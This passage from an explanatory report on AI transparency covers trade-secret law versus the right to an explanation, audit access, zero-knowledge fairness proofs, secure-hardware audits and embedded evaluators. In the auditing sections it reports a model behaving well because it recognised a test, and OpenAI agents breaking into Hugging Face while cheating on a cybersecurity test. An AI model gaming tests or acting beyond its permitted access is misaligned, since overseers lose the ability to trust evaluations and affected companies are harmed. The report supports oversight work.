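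Hiding the trace makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. A competitor can still train on the final answers and can ask the model to show its working in them. Oksuz and colleagues describe the same limitation when other kinds of explanation are withheld, since attackers can sometimes build a substitute model from predictions alone.

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all said that outsiders were distilling their models on a large scale. Such a complaint involves three claims that need different evidence. The first is that many accounts sent coordinated queries, which a developer can see in its logs. The second is that a particular company controlled those accounts, which depends on payment records, network addresses and similar clues. The third is that the company trained a model on the answers, and the best evidence for that is in the company's training data.

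Outsiders can't check the first two claims without access to the developer's records, so they rely largely on its word. The three developers may well be right, but they compete with the companies that would benefit from distillation. A resemblance between two models is weak evidence that one developer queried the other's model, because public web pages contain many answers from popular models and a developer may have trained on those pages instead.

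Legitimate research can also look like distillation. CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1, described earlier, involved 30,250 systematic coding prompts. A provider that received such a series from an unknown customer might reasonably suspect an attempt to collect training data. If it blocked the account, it could stop an investigation into its own product.

With only a summary, a programmer whose AI agent deleted the wrong file can't see which step went wrong, and a security team can't check whether an agent followed an instruction hidden in a web page. If the developer charges for the text it withholds, customers also can't tell whether that text was worth paying for.

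Auditors also lose evidence when they see only summaries. Even a complete trace can omit what produced an answer, and a summary may leave out more. Suppose 20% of a model's full traces mention a shortcut. As calculated earlier, an auditor who reads 14 of them has a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention. If the summaries keep only a quarter of those mentions, the rate falls to 5% and the auditor must read 59 summaries for the same chance. If the summariser always drops such mentions, reading more summaries won't help. The developer can still search the full traces, but the customer has to trust the developer to look and to report what it finds.

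## How does the law weigh explanation against trade secrets?

In February 2025, the European Union's highest court ruled that people refused credit by an automated system can demand an explanation. It also ruled that a company can't avoid giving one merely by calling its method a trade secret, though the company does not normally have to hand over the formula. The United States has no such general right, so the result depends on who made the decision and which law the person can use.

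### What makes information a trade secret

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it meets three conditions, which the Court of Justice of the European Union quotes in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret, and whoever controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

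A bank's model weights can meet all three conditions for a trade secret. The features the model uses are less certain to qualify, since every lender knows that debt matters, but the exact list and the way the bank combines them may. Training data, such as a language model developer's selection of web pages, may qualify even if each item is public, because the definition covers information that is secret "as a body".

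Legal protection depends partly on security, because the owner of a trade secret must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A company that leaves its model's weights on an open server may lose trade secret protection for them. Protection also ends once the information becomes generally known, and owners resist even modest disclosures partly because they can't take them back. Unlike a patent holder, who gets exclusive rights for a fixed period in exchange for publishing the invention, the owner of a trade secret has no claim against a competitor who works out the same thing independently. The law also generally lets people study and test a product they lawfully hold, unless a contract or some other duty forbids it. A competitor who rebuilt a loan model from its answers might therefore have broken the terms of service without stealing a trade secret.

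### A refused phone contract in Vienna

In the European case, a phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to conclude that she could not afford it. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from disclosing more.

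The agency lost in October 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the Austrian court held that this was not enough for her to understand her score. The ruling became final, but the agency supplied nothing further. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK then sued the city, and a second Austrian court asked an expert what the agency would have to disclose.

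The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated in the same way over the six months before and after hers. CK had good reason to want to check. The information the agency had sent her showed very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found her unable to pay €10 a month.

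The Austrian court referred the case to the Court of Justice. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". It also gives them the right to put their point of view and contest the decision. The Court reasoned that nobody can use those rights without understanding why the decision was made. A company must therefore explain, concisely and clearly, which of the person's data it used and what procedure and principles it actually applied to them, however complicated the system is.

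Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step of the calculation meets this standard, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The bank could tell its refused applicant that it would have approved the application if the debt had been £4,000 instead of £10,000. An applicant who knew that £6,000 of the debt belonged to somebody with the same name would then have grounds to contest the refusal.

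The Court did less to help CK check whether an explanation is true. It said she could obtain the profile the agency had actually sent to the phone company, and that the agency must explain why it differed from the one it had shown her. But she would still be relying on the agency's own account.

The Court rejected an Austrian rule that normally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A country can't decide the outcome in advance, because a data protection authority or court must weigh the interests in each case. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which decides how much the person may see and may still rule in the company's favour.

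This procedure starts only when the company pleads secrecy, so it misses a company that gives a simple but false explanation instead. The authority can demand the facts, but it needs someone to give it a reason to investigate. CK had such a reason only because the agency's two accounts contradicted each other.

### What national courts have done since

Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about explanations of credit scores. The most detailed court order came from a regional court in Bavaria, Germany, in LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). The case concerned a woman who had applied for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000 from several banks, all of which refused her. The court ordered a credit agency to state each score it had sent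 to those banks, the data it had used, and what the score would have been without each item of data.

The court anticipated one problem with this method. If a person has two unpaid bills and either alone is enough to ruin the score, removing just one doesn't change the score, so an item-by-item list would make both look harmless. The court told the agency to group similar items in such cases and report what the score would be without the whole group.

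Another problem is that it did not define "without". The bank's applicant, with an income of 30, a debt of 10 and two years in the job, scored 16 against a cut-off of 28. If the bank removes the debt, the score is 36 and the debt appears to have caused the refusal. If it substitutes the reference applicant's debt of 5, the score is 26 and the debt appears not to have mattered. An unpaid bill can be left out, but an income must have some value, even if it is zero, so somebody has to choose a substitute.

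LG Bayreuth gave two reasons why its order would not reveal the agency's trade secret. It saw no sign that outsiders could rebuild the system from such explanations, and it thought the agency's commercial position depended less on its software than on the many companies that regularly supply it with data. The first reason is weak for a model that only adds up weighted features, because the figures in an explanation reveal the weights much as SHAP shares do, and one letter may reveal many of them. The second reason is stronger, because a rival with the formula but without the incoming data would have little to sell. The agency had also announced that it would give comparable explanations in future.

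The woman received €3,000 for feeling powerless because she did not know which of her data counted against her. The court acknowledged that the banks might well have refused her even if the agency had followed the rules.

This order departed from the practice of German courts. In 2014, under an earlier data protection law, the Federal Court of Justice treated score formulas as trade secrets. According to a summary in Blasek's conference slides (2025), the protection also covered the weighting of individual elements and the choice of comparison groups, and it took priority over the person's interest in transparency.

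Other claimants have since failed for a different reason. The right to this explanation exists only if there was an automated decision, and a credit agency can say that the bank decided. The Court of Justice partly dealt with this in a 2023 case about Schufa, Germany's main credit agency, by holding that calculating a score is itself a decision if the bank's choice depends decisively on it. Courts now disagree about who has to prove that the bank's choice depended on the score. In Bayreuth, the judge presumed that banks rely on scores they pay for, and left the agency to show otherwise.

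OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), an appeal court's notice that it intended to reject a claim, puts the burden on the applicant. A scoring agency had told three banks that the applicant had a 1.93% or 3.92% chance of meeting his obligations. The court did not accept that these scores had decided anything, because lenders also look at income, assets and recorded defaults. It added that the agency knew no more than the applicant about how the banks made their decisions. OLG München, another appeal court, took a similar view the following month in *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025).

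Austria's highest administrative court agrees that the mere possibility of an automated decision is not enough. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) overturned a lower court's ruling in favour of a man who had first asked for his data in April 2021. A mail-order company had looked up his credit score. The lower court had found that such companies could refuse a payment method automatically, but had not established that anyone had made such a decision about him.

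To learn how the agency calculated a score, the applicant must prove how the lender reached its decision, which only the lender knows. The rule is logical in principle, since an explanation has to be about something, but it leaves the applicant dependent on the lender. OLG Nürnberg noted that the GDPR also binds the lender, so the applicant can ask the lender directly. The lender may reply that it doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Blasek's diagram places the applicant between a bank that can't explain the score and an agency that says it decided nothing.

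Some claimants succeed. The privacy campaign group noyb (2025) published a redacted decision against a company that automatically calculated a "RiskIndicator" and passed it on. The company had subjected the claimant to an unlawful automated decision and had not told him that it existed or how it worked.

### What the AI Act adds

The GDPR gives rights to the person affected, while most of the EU's AI Act regulates the companies that supply and use AI systems. The Act's strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Four of its articles deal with the conflict between explanation and secrecy.

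Article 13 requires the supplier to design a high-risk system so that the customer running it can interpret its output. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, tested level of cybersecurity and known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. A bank that bought a face check could therefore find error rates by group and security information in the same document. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, with measures against attacks such as data poisoning.

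Article 78 requires the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only the information they strictly need. Article 86 lets an affected person ask whoever used the system for a clear explanation of its role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions based on a system's output even if a person made the final choice, which could help applicants whose lenders also considered other facts. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking and financial law, expects that the Dun & Bradstreet judgment could help courts decide how much such an explanation must contain.

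Most of these provisions do not apply yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect in July 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), in the National Law Review, reports that they postponed the high-risk duties. Articles 13 and 15 will apply to uses such as credit scoring from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Article 78 already applies. Article 86 depends on the same classification of high-risk systems, so applicants will probably have little use for it before December 2027.

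### Secret scores in American courts

In the United States, the best-known disputes involve public bodies, because the constitutional guarantee of due process applies to governments, not private lenders. (Lenders must by law give the main reasons for refusing credit, much like the ranked reasons in the previous section.) Two courts reached contrasting results within about a year.

*State v. Loomis* (2016) concerned COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. A Wisconsin judge referred to Eric Loomis's high scores when sentencing him to prison. The maker kept secret how the tool weighted its factors, and Loomis argued that he needed this information to challenge the scores' scientific validity. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records used to produce the scores, and that the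 scores had not determined the sentence. It also required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the tool's limitations, including the secrecy.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers* (2017), a school district used a private company's scores to justify dismissing teachers. The scores estimated teachers' effect on their pupils' test results. A federal judge in Texas allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. Even their expert, who had more access to the software than any teacher could get, could not reproduce them. The judge did not order the company to reveal its method. He reasoned that if a public body can't use a secret method fairly, it should stop using it and let the company keep its secret. The parties settled before trial.

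The cases differ partly because the sentencing judge had other reasons for the sentence, while a Houston teacher could lose their job because of a score. But the courts also disagreed about how much a person learns from seeing the inputs. Suppose an applicant to the bank has an income of 40, a debt of 10 and two years in the job. The bank's original formula gives 40 − 2 × 10 + 0.1 × 40 × 2 = 28, which is just enough for the loan. If a programmer mistakenly makes the software subtract the debt three times instead of twice, the score falls to 18. Every input is still correct, so checking the inputs, which satisfied the Wisconsin court, would not reveal the error.

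Neither decision settles the matter nationally, because Loomis binds only Wisconsin's courts and the Houston ruling was a trial judge's decision at an early stage. Houston's remedy is attractive because it makes the public body choose between keeping the method secret and using it for high-stakes decisions, but it doesn't help someone in CK's position, who faces private companies.

### California's disclosure laws

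California has passed laws that require public disclosure. Assembly Bill 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers who offer generative AI to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover the data's sources, when the developer collected it, whether it includes copyrighted works or personal information, and any use of synthetic data. The bill's sponsor said in a statement quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* that consumers could use this information to compare competing systems.

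Elon Musk's company xAI sued just before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called its datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public". The company brought claims about free speech, the taking of property and vague legislation. According to an article reposted by SoylentNews, xAI argued that if OpenAI learned xAI was using an important dataset that OpenAI lacked, OpenAI would almost certainly acquire it. xAI also said that even the size of a dataset would show competitors how much data it still lacked.

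Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that, to win its property claim, xAI had to show that the law would force it to disclose actual trade secrets. Bernal found that it had offered "frequent abstractions and hypotheticals" instead. He also rejected the idea that no consumer could use the summaries. He gave the example of someone checking whether a model had been trained on certain medical data before relying on it.

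Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that the court ruled only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, not that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the appeal court heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had published no decision by 28 November.

Developers who claim secrecy can't describe the harm precisely in public without causing some of it. But courts can receive such details under seal, so xAI's vagueness counts against it. Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that xAI's competitors Anthropic and OpenAI have already published summaries. This also weakens xAI's claim, because either the law does not force developers to reveal much of value or these two companies accepted the loss.

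The benefit to the public may be modest as well. According to Popular AI, an illustrator who wonders whether a model learned from one of their drawings might find a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summary to a list of ingredients and point out that researchers found child sexual abuse material in a widely used image dataset because they could inspect it. That example supports giving researchers access to datasets more than it supports summaries, which probably wouldn't have mentioned the material.

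Senate Bill 53, another California law, requires the largest developers of the most capable models to publish their safety framework and reports on new models, but lets them redact whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version and describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for removing it allows, so readers can at least see that something is missing. However, the developer decides what to remove, which is the kind of decision that the Court of Justice took away from credit agencies.

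### What secrecy pays for

The economic argument for secrecy is that companies would not build some products without it. Suppose a credit agency can spend €10 million on a better model, which will earn an extra €4 million a year until competitors match it. If the secret lasts five years, the agency earns €20 million and makes a profit of €10 million. If disclosure lets competitors catch up after one year, it earns €4 million and loses €6 million. An agency that expected this loss would not build the model, and good borrowers whom the old model wrongly rejects would still be refused. Because they would not know that a better model could have been built, none of them would go to court to argue for secrecy.

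Once a trade secret leaks, the law can't easily repair the damage. The agency would have to prove that a competitor copied its method rather than discovering it independently, and most of the evidence would be on the competitor's computers. A small company with one good idea may have more to lose than a large one, because a large company can quickly buy the same data once it knows what to buy. Judges can bind a few lawyers and experts to confidentiality, but no agency could realistically do the same with every refused applicant.

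This argument is strong against publishing a whole model, but its strength against explaining individual decisions depends on how much sooner the explanations let competitors catch up. If explanations cut the time competitors need from five years to four, the agency in the example still makes €6 million and still builds the model. An agency that wants to refuse all explanations should therefore have to show that they would cut that time by much more than a year, which is an empirical question like those in the previous section.

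### Contesting a decision that nobody can examine

An applicant who is refused without an explanation can object to the result but must guess what is wrong with it. The data may be false, the software may contain a mistake, or the model may use a feature that the law forbids, and each fault needs a different objection. In Bayreuth, the woman claimed that the agency had used her age and sex. The agency denied it, and the court dismissed that part of her case. But the court also ordered the agency to provide an explanation listing every item used, which would at least commit it to an answer that a regulator could check.

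A company might reply that people can contest a decision without examining the model. The GDPR generally lets them ask for a human to intervene, and a bank employee could reassess the application from payslips and bank statements. For an applicant with an unusual history, this may be faster and more useful than any explanation. The review works less well if the employee sees the model's score first and defers to it. It also leaves any fault in the model in place for everyone who doesn't complain, and it can't reveal discrimination that shows up only across many decisions.

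CK's case is the best argument for examination. The explanation she received pointed to good credit, and if she had received only that, she would have had no reason to think the agency had told her anything untrue.

### Different information for different recipients

Much of the conflict between explanation and trade secrets eases when the law requires different disclosures for different recipients. A regulator needs more detail than a one-page letter to do its job, but applicants have no use for a model's million parameters.

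| Recipient | What these laws provide | What can stay secret from them | What they may still lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected person | An explanation of their own decision | The full formula and other people's data | A way to check that the explanation is true |
| Customer running the system | Accuracy, limitations and, where appropriate, results by group (from December 2027 for credit scoring) | Weights and training data | The reasons for individual errors |
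| Regulator | Whatever it needs for its task | Little, but its staff must keep secrets | A reason to look at a particular case |
| Court | The disputed information, if a company pleads secrecy | Little from the judge, more from the other side | Technical expertise |
| Public | In California, training-data summaries and redacted safety documents | Individual records and redacted passages | Enough detail to test the claims |

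Regulators and courts can see the most at the least commercial risk, because the law obliges them to protect what they see. Under EU rules for trade secret cases, a judge may limit access to documents and hearings to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers, and may publish a version of the judgment without the secrets. The Court of Justice allowed a national court to pass some or all of the information to the other side, but it did not say that the exact rules for trade secret cases apply to requests for an explanation.

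Under such arrangements, the affected person must trust somebody else's examination. That is reasonable if the examiner can understand the system, but judges often need help, as the Vienna court did when it appointed an expert. The process can also be slow. The ruling in CK's favour against the agency became final in 2019, and more than five years later she was still waiting for an explanation of why she had been refused a €10 phone contract.

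## Can a model be audited without being disclosed?

Applicants who must trust someone else's audit of a model need the auditor to have enough access to find its faults, but the model's owner wants to keep its parameters and data from leaking. Some audits limit this conflict by only querying the model. Others use cryptographic proofs, secure hardware or confidential work at the developer's offices to check more without publishing the model.

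### What each level of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access to the black-box and white-box kinds. It covers source code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. An auditor can have one kind of access without another. For example, an auditor with every parameter of the bank's model may still not know which branches supplied the loan records.

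| Access | What the auditor can do | What this could establish about the bank's model |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send test cases and search for inputs that cause failures | Approval rates by group, and that particular failures exist |
| Grey-box | Also use some internal information, such as probabilities | How close a decision was |
| White-box | Also use gradients and internal states, and train the model further | What information the model uses, and some failures that queries would miss |
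| Outside-the-box | Read the code, data and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the bank knew |

Casper and colleagues argue that queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. An auditor with white-box access can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail, which is often far more efficient than guessing. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether harmful abilities the developer tried to remove come back.

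Internal states can even provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot panders to its users' politics. Conversations can reveal examples of pandering, but they can't rule it out. But if no classifier can predict from the model's internal states whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander.

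Queries also test the whole service at once, so an auditor who gets a refusal can't tell whether the model refused or a separate filter blocked the request. The difference matters for security because someone who steals the parameters gets the model without the filter.

Google took the opposite view in 2021 while lobbying the EU over the AI Act. It claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest case for auditing through queries. It treats this black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. The same black-box test works on any type of model, carries less risk for the developer than deeper access, and measures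 what the system does.

Later experiments partly support both sides. In the AuditBench tests described earlier, black-box tools helped an AI auditor more than white-box tools did. But Gurnee and colleagues had to alter a model's internal states to discover that it had behaved well in a blackmail test partly because it recognised the test. Deeper access is probably most valuable when a model may behave differently in an audit than in real use. Providers can also stage explanations and answers for an auditor, so the auditor must verify that the tested model is the deployed one.

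### How many queries a fairness audit needs

An auditor can measure approval rates with black-box access alone, but it may take thousands of queries. Suppose the auditor submits n applications from each group, drawn at random from real applicants, and finds approval rates of p₀ and p₁. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for the gap between them is about

1.96 × √[(p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)) / n]

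When both rates are near 50%, each product is about 0.25 and their sum is 0.5. For a margin of 2 percentage points, the auditor needs

n = 1.96² × 0.5 / 0.02² ≈ 4,800

applications per group, or 9,600 in all. Halving the margin to one point would quadruple the number, to about 19,200 per group. If both rates were near 5%, about 900 per group would be enough for a 2-point margin, but an error of that size would matter much more.

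Comparing approval rates among good borrowers takes more records, because the auditor must also know who repaid. In the earlier example, the bank approved 80% of good borrowers in each group. At that rate, the auditor needs about 3,070 good borrowers per group for a 2-point margin. Since 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 would repay, that requires records of about 5,100 people from group 0 and 7,700 from group 1.

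The auditor can use fewer queries by asking a narrower question. Suppose the auditor submits each application twice, changing only the applicant's name, and the decision differs in 4% of the pairs. About 380 pairs then give the same 2-point margin. But this test shows only whether names affect the decision. A model that is never given names may still approve one group far less often because of income or address.

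All these audits take more queries than some of the extraction attacks described earlier, so a bank that allows them has to trust the auditor.

### Proving fairness without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof could let the bank answer the auditor's question without accepting any queries. The proof starts from a commitment, a short string that the bank computes from the model's parameters and a random number. Nobody can feasibly work out the parameters from the string, and the bank can't feasibly find different parameters that match it.

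1. The bank publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The bank and the auditor agree on an exact condition, such as approval rates that differ by no more than two points on a given set of records.
3. The bank does the calculation in private and produces a proof that the committed model meets the condition.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment and learns only that the condition holds.
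5. With each later decision, the bank sends the applicant a proof that the committed model made it.

The last step ties the audit to the decisions that people actually receive.

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) built FairProof, a system of this kind for fully connected neural networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They designed their own fairness certification method to suit the proofs, which require far less computation for some kinds of arithmetic than for others. They report that the system is practical to run.

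OATH, the system in *Secure and Confidential Certificates of Online Fairness* (2024), accepts any model that gives each person a numerical score and compares it with a threshold. The provider commits to the model and a set of calibration records, adjusts the model's decisions until they satisfy a fairness measure on those records, and proves that they do. The proof relies on a separate method for proving that the model's outputs are correct. With the sample size above, the bank would have to prove 9,600 scores, and proving each one takes much more computation than calculating it.

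*FairZK* (2025) avoids most of this work by measuring fairness from the model's parameters and summary information about the inputs. For example, in a linear model, the gap between two groups' average scores depends only on the weights and the groups' average features. The simplified formula subtracts twice an applicant's debt from their income. If group 0 has an average income of 40 and an average debt of 8, and group 1 has averages of 36 and 9, their average scores are 24 and 18. The bank could prove that one calculation instead of thousands. For more complicated models, FairZK can handle quantities such as the spectral norm, the most a layer's weights can stretch the difference between two inputs.

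FairZK produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds, which is fast enough for a yearly audit of a loan model. But the largest model in the poisoning experiments described earlier had 13 billion parameters, nearly 280 times as many.

A valid proof covers only the statement that the bank chose to prove. For example, equal average scores don't guarantee equal approval rates. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) points out that the proof in another system, Confidential-PROFITT, applies to a dataset that the provider chose, and suggests that the auditor could sample the data instead. A proof of fairness also doesn't show whether the model contains a backdoor or whether the records describe people correctly. No proof can establish that the agreed measure of fairness was the right one.

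The same method could help people in CK's position, who can't check whether an explanation is true. The bank could commit to a reference record as well as to the model, then prove that it calculated an applicant's SHAP shares correctly from both. The applicant wouldn't have to trust the bank's arithmetic. But a correct calculation from a poorly chosen reference would still be a poor explanation, and the shares would reveal as much about the model as they do without a proof.

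### Audits inside secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner can't normally look into. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes using these processors to audit an AI model without exposing it or other sensitive data.

In a typical arrangement, the developer loads an encrypted model onto the hardware and the auditor loads an encrypted set of tests, and neither receives what the other loaded. The hardware computes a digital fingerprint of the model and of the test program, runs the tests, and signs a report of the fingerprints and results. Anyone can check the signature against the hardware manufacturer's public key. If the developer also serves its customers from such hardware, the customers can check that the model they are using has the same fingerprint as the audited one.

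The processor runs the model as ordinary software and doesn't have to prove every multiplication, so this method suits much larger models than zero-knowledge proofs do. The disadvantage is that everyone must trust the hardware and, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges, the companies that provide it. Anyone who obtained a manufacturer's signing key could sign false reports. The processor must also resist attacks by people with physical access to it, and *Attestable Audits* cites research on a practical attack called BadRAM.

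Somebody also has to check the test program, because a signature on a badly designed test proves only that the test ran. The program runs only the tests its author thought of. An auditor who notices something odd in the results may want to look at the training data or ask an engineer, which requires a different kind of access.

### Evaluators inside the company

Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors study a model in a secure room at the developer's offices, so that the parameters never leave the building. They point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites, and to financial auditors, whose contracts and professional rules require confidentiality. They argue that a developer's own staff may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly hire one another's researchers.

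Developers had been giving outsiders more access for some time before any outsider worked inside a developer. For a review in 2025, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating developers also provided their most capable internal models, with full reasoning traces, but kept the right to approve which non-public information METR disclosed. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff.

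In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. The incident increased pressure for deeper access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo is itself an evaluator and benefits if companies accept the argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

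On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. This pledge is much weaker than a promise of employee-like access, because a company could meet it by showing an auditor only a few documents. The accord is also voluntary, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes.

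Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto their findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to them without revealing what they cover. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic withholds the model's architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it may share details when the stakes justify it.

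OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), on terms that differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in December, of how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.

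| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main limits on access | No customer data or legally privileged information, and usually no model architecture | OpenAI may withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons | Selected models and tests, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can challenge publicly | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
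| Other limits on publishing | No veto over findings | Needs confirmation of facts learned from employees | No results about internal-only models |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not already approved.

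Apollo may publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, so an employee's warning that a test was badly designed might never reach the public. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce will publish a list of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers can see where evidence is missing.

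METR's work at OpenAI focuses on misbehaviour in one large training run, which is a narrower scope than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes all four projects but objects that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This omission is serious because a company can test its models well and then ignore the results.

Evaluators need time as well as access. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the outside team that first investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. The team had so much material that it left much of the analysis to AI agents, and it acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than human researchers'.

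The evaluators' independence also varies. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI provides computing power and workspace. Anthropic pays its evaluator Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, so a poor review could cost Accenture more than the audit fee. Tom's Guide reports that a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess.

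These first assessments do not cover fairness between groups. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and Anthropic's arrangements concern risk, biological and chemical weapons, and whether models behave as intended. To learn whether the same models treat people from different groups equally, researchers must still rely mostly on queries.

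### The Illinois audit law

Developers can withdraw voluntary access at any time. Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) states that the requirement applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and earned more than $500 million in the preceding year.

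The law is more specific about access than the White House accord. Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the work. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these include unredacted versions of documents the developer published with redactions. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written while SB 315 was still a bill, says the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, which cannot depend on the result.

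These rules settle several disputes over the voluntary schemes, but the audit has a narrower scope. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. This includes checking that the developer follows its own published safety framework, so a developer could pass by following a mediocre one. The framework covers catastrophic risks and the security of the most advanced models. A bank that sells an unfair loan model would not need an audit under this law.

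The public and the state may also see less than the auditor does. DLA Piper (2026) finds no provision that explicitly entitles any state body, including the responsible agency, to the unredacted audit reports. Developers must keep each report for as long as they deploy a frontier model, plus five years. The complete report would therefore exist, but officials who suspected that a redaction hid a serious fault would need some other legal power to read it.

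## How can one assurance case cover security, explainability and fairness?

The Illinois law does not apply to a bank's face check, so the bank has to decide what to test and what result is good enough. It can record both decisions in an assurance case, which links each claim about the system to the evidence for it.

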